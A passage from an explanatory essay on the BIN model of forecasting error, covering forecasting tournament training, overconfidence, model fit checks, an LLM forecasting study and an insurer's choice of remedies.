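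The model estimates how closely forecasters' readings move together, but it can't separate shared errors from shared information. The pooling results give a rough idea of how much of the noise is shared. Removing all BIN noise from untrained individuals would improve their Brier score by a little over 0.1, and simple averaging improved it by 0.07 by reducing noise. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shapley credit depends on what else changes. Still, they suggest that most of the BIN noise in the tournament was personal and some was shared.

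Language models give a less encouraging example. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to forecast news events, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. They asked every copy the same 965 new questions five times. They suggest that a forecaster with little bias but more BIN noise may be the better choice when someone can average repeated forecasts. Some of their figures fit this, since the copy with the least BIN noise gained the least from taking the median of its five answers, only 0.0026 in Brier score. But the copy with the most BIN noise gained only 0.0030, while the original model, which had less BIN noise than that copy, gained 0.0073. This is weak evidence, because the gains are small and each copy in the first set was trained only once. It is what one would expect, though, if much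 of a model's BIN noise is the same in all its answers.

Overconfidence is a more serious complication for the result about training. Psychologists usually call it a bias, but BIN counts it as noise, because random errors make forecasts too extreme and the model has no other term for that. Suppose events happen half the time, and all forecasters read the same evidence correctly, with information of 0.30 and no bias or BIN noise. Then they all become overconfident in the same way, so that every 70% becomes 85% and every 30% becomes 15%. They still agree perfectly and no randomness has been added, but the model's equations now give information of 0.50 and BIN noise of 0.34. Averaging these forecasts would change nothing, while a formula that pulls them back towards 50% would correct them completely.

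The tournament's course warned people about overconfidence, so some of the 6.2% may be the kind of improvement its designers intended, classified under a different label. Satopää and colleagues explicitly reserve "bias" for forecasts that are systematically too high or too low, and they point out that random errors produce overconfidence. But the reported results don't show how much of the overconfidence came from random errors and how much from a habit that forecasters shared.

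Missing information also combines task noise with avoidable error. An information score of 1 means knowing the outcome in advance. Untrained individuals scored only 0.34, partly because some information was unavailable to anyone a month ahead, which is task noise, and partly because they overlooked evidence that existed, which is avoidable error. Superforecasters scored 0.60, so people could reach at least that level on these questions. A group at 0.34 therefore has room to improve by reading more carefully, while a group at 0.60 may need a new source or have to wait for events.

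A final doubt is that BIN noise may include error from a poor fit between the model and the data. If the model fits the treatment group better than the control group, the treatment will appear to have reduced BIN noise when it hasn't. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and there is some sign of misfit. Their formula and published estimates give expected Brier scores of about 0.20 for trained teams and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.14 and 0.08. The expected difference between the groups is nearly right (0.065 against an actual 0.06), so the misfit seems to affect both about equally. The division of that difference into three parts is less certain.

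Satopää and colleagues give several reasons to trust the model anyway:

- It recovered the true values from simulated data with reasonable accuracy, even when the data broke its assumptions about bell curves and independent questions.
- Versions without BIN noise or without bias fitted the tournament data worse.
- The fall in BIN noise appeared with all three treatments, which differ a good deal from one another.
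- In a small experiment, people predicted the moves of computer players in a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The researchers gave some of them about twice as many past rounds to study, falsified a few moves at random for others, and for a third group falsified moves only from cooperation to betrayal. The model picked up the part that they had changed in each case.

The experiment is the most direct of these checks because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They call it a pilot, and it does not settle how the model classifies overconfidence or errors that people share.

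### Choosing the next remedy

The evidence supports a one-to-one match between part and remedy for averaging, but only when the errors are personal and the average is taken on the hidden scale. It doesn't support one for training. An organization that bought the tournament's training course to fix a large bias would have seen its accuracy rise and might well have concluded that the bias was gone, when nearly all of it remained. Teams, prediction markets and recalibration each changed several parts at once.

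The only way to learn which part a particular remedy reduces is therefore to try it on some of the judges. The result affects what is worth buying next. Before either course, the insurer's best choice was to buy three $60 estimates per claim, and it still is after course 1, which leaves the variance at 125. Course 2 lowers the variance to 50. At $4 per unit of squared error, the second estimate then saves $100, but the third saves only $33, less than its price. The firm should then stop at two and spend the rest on reducing the bias.
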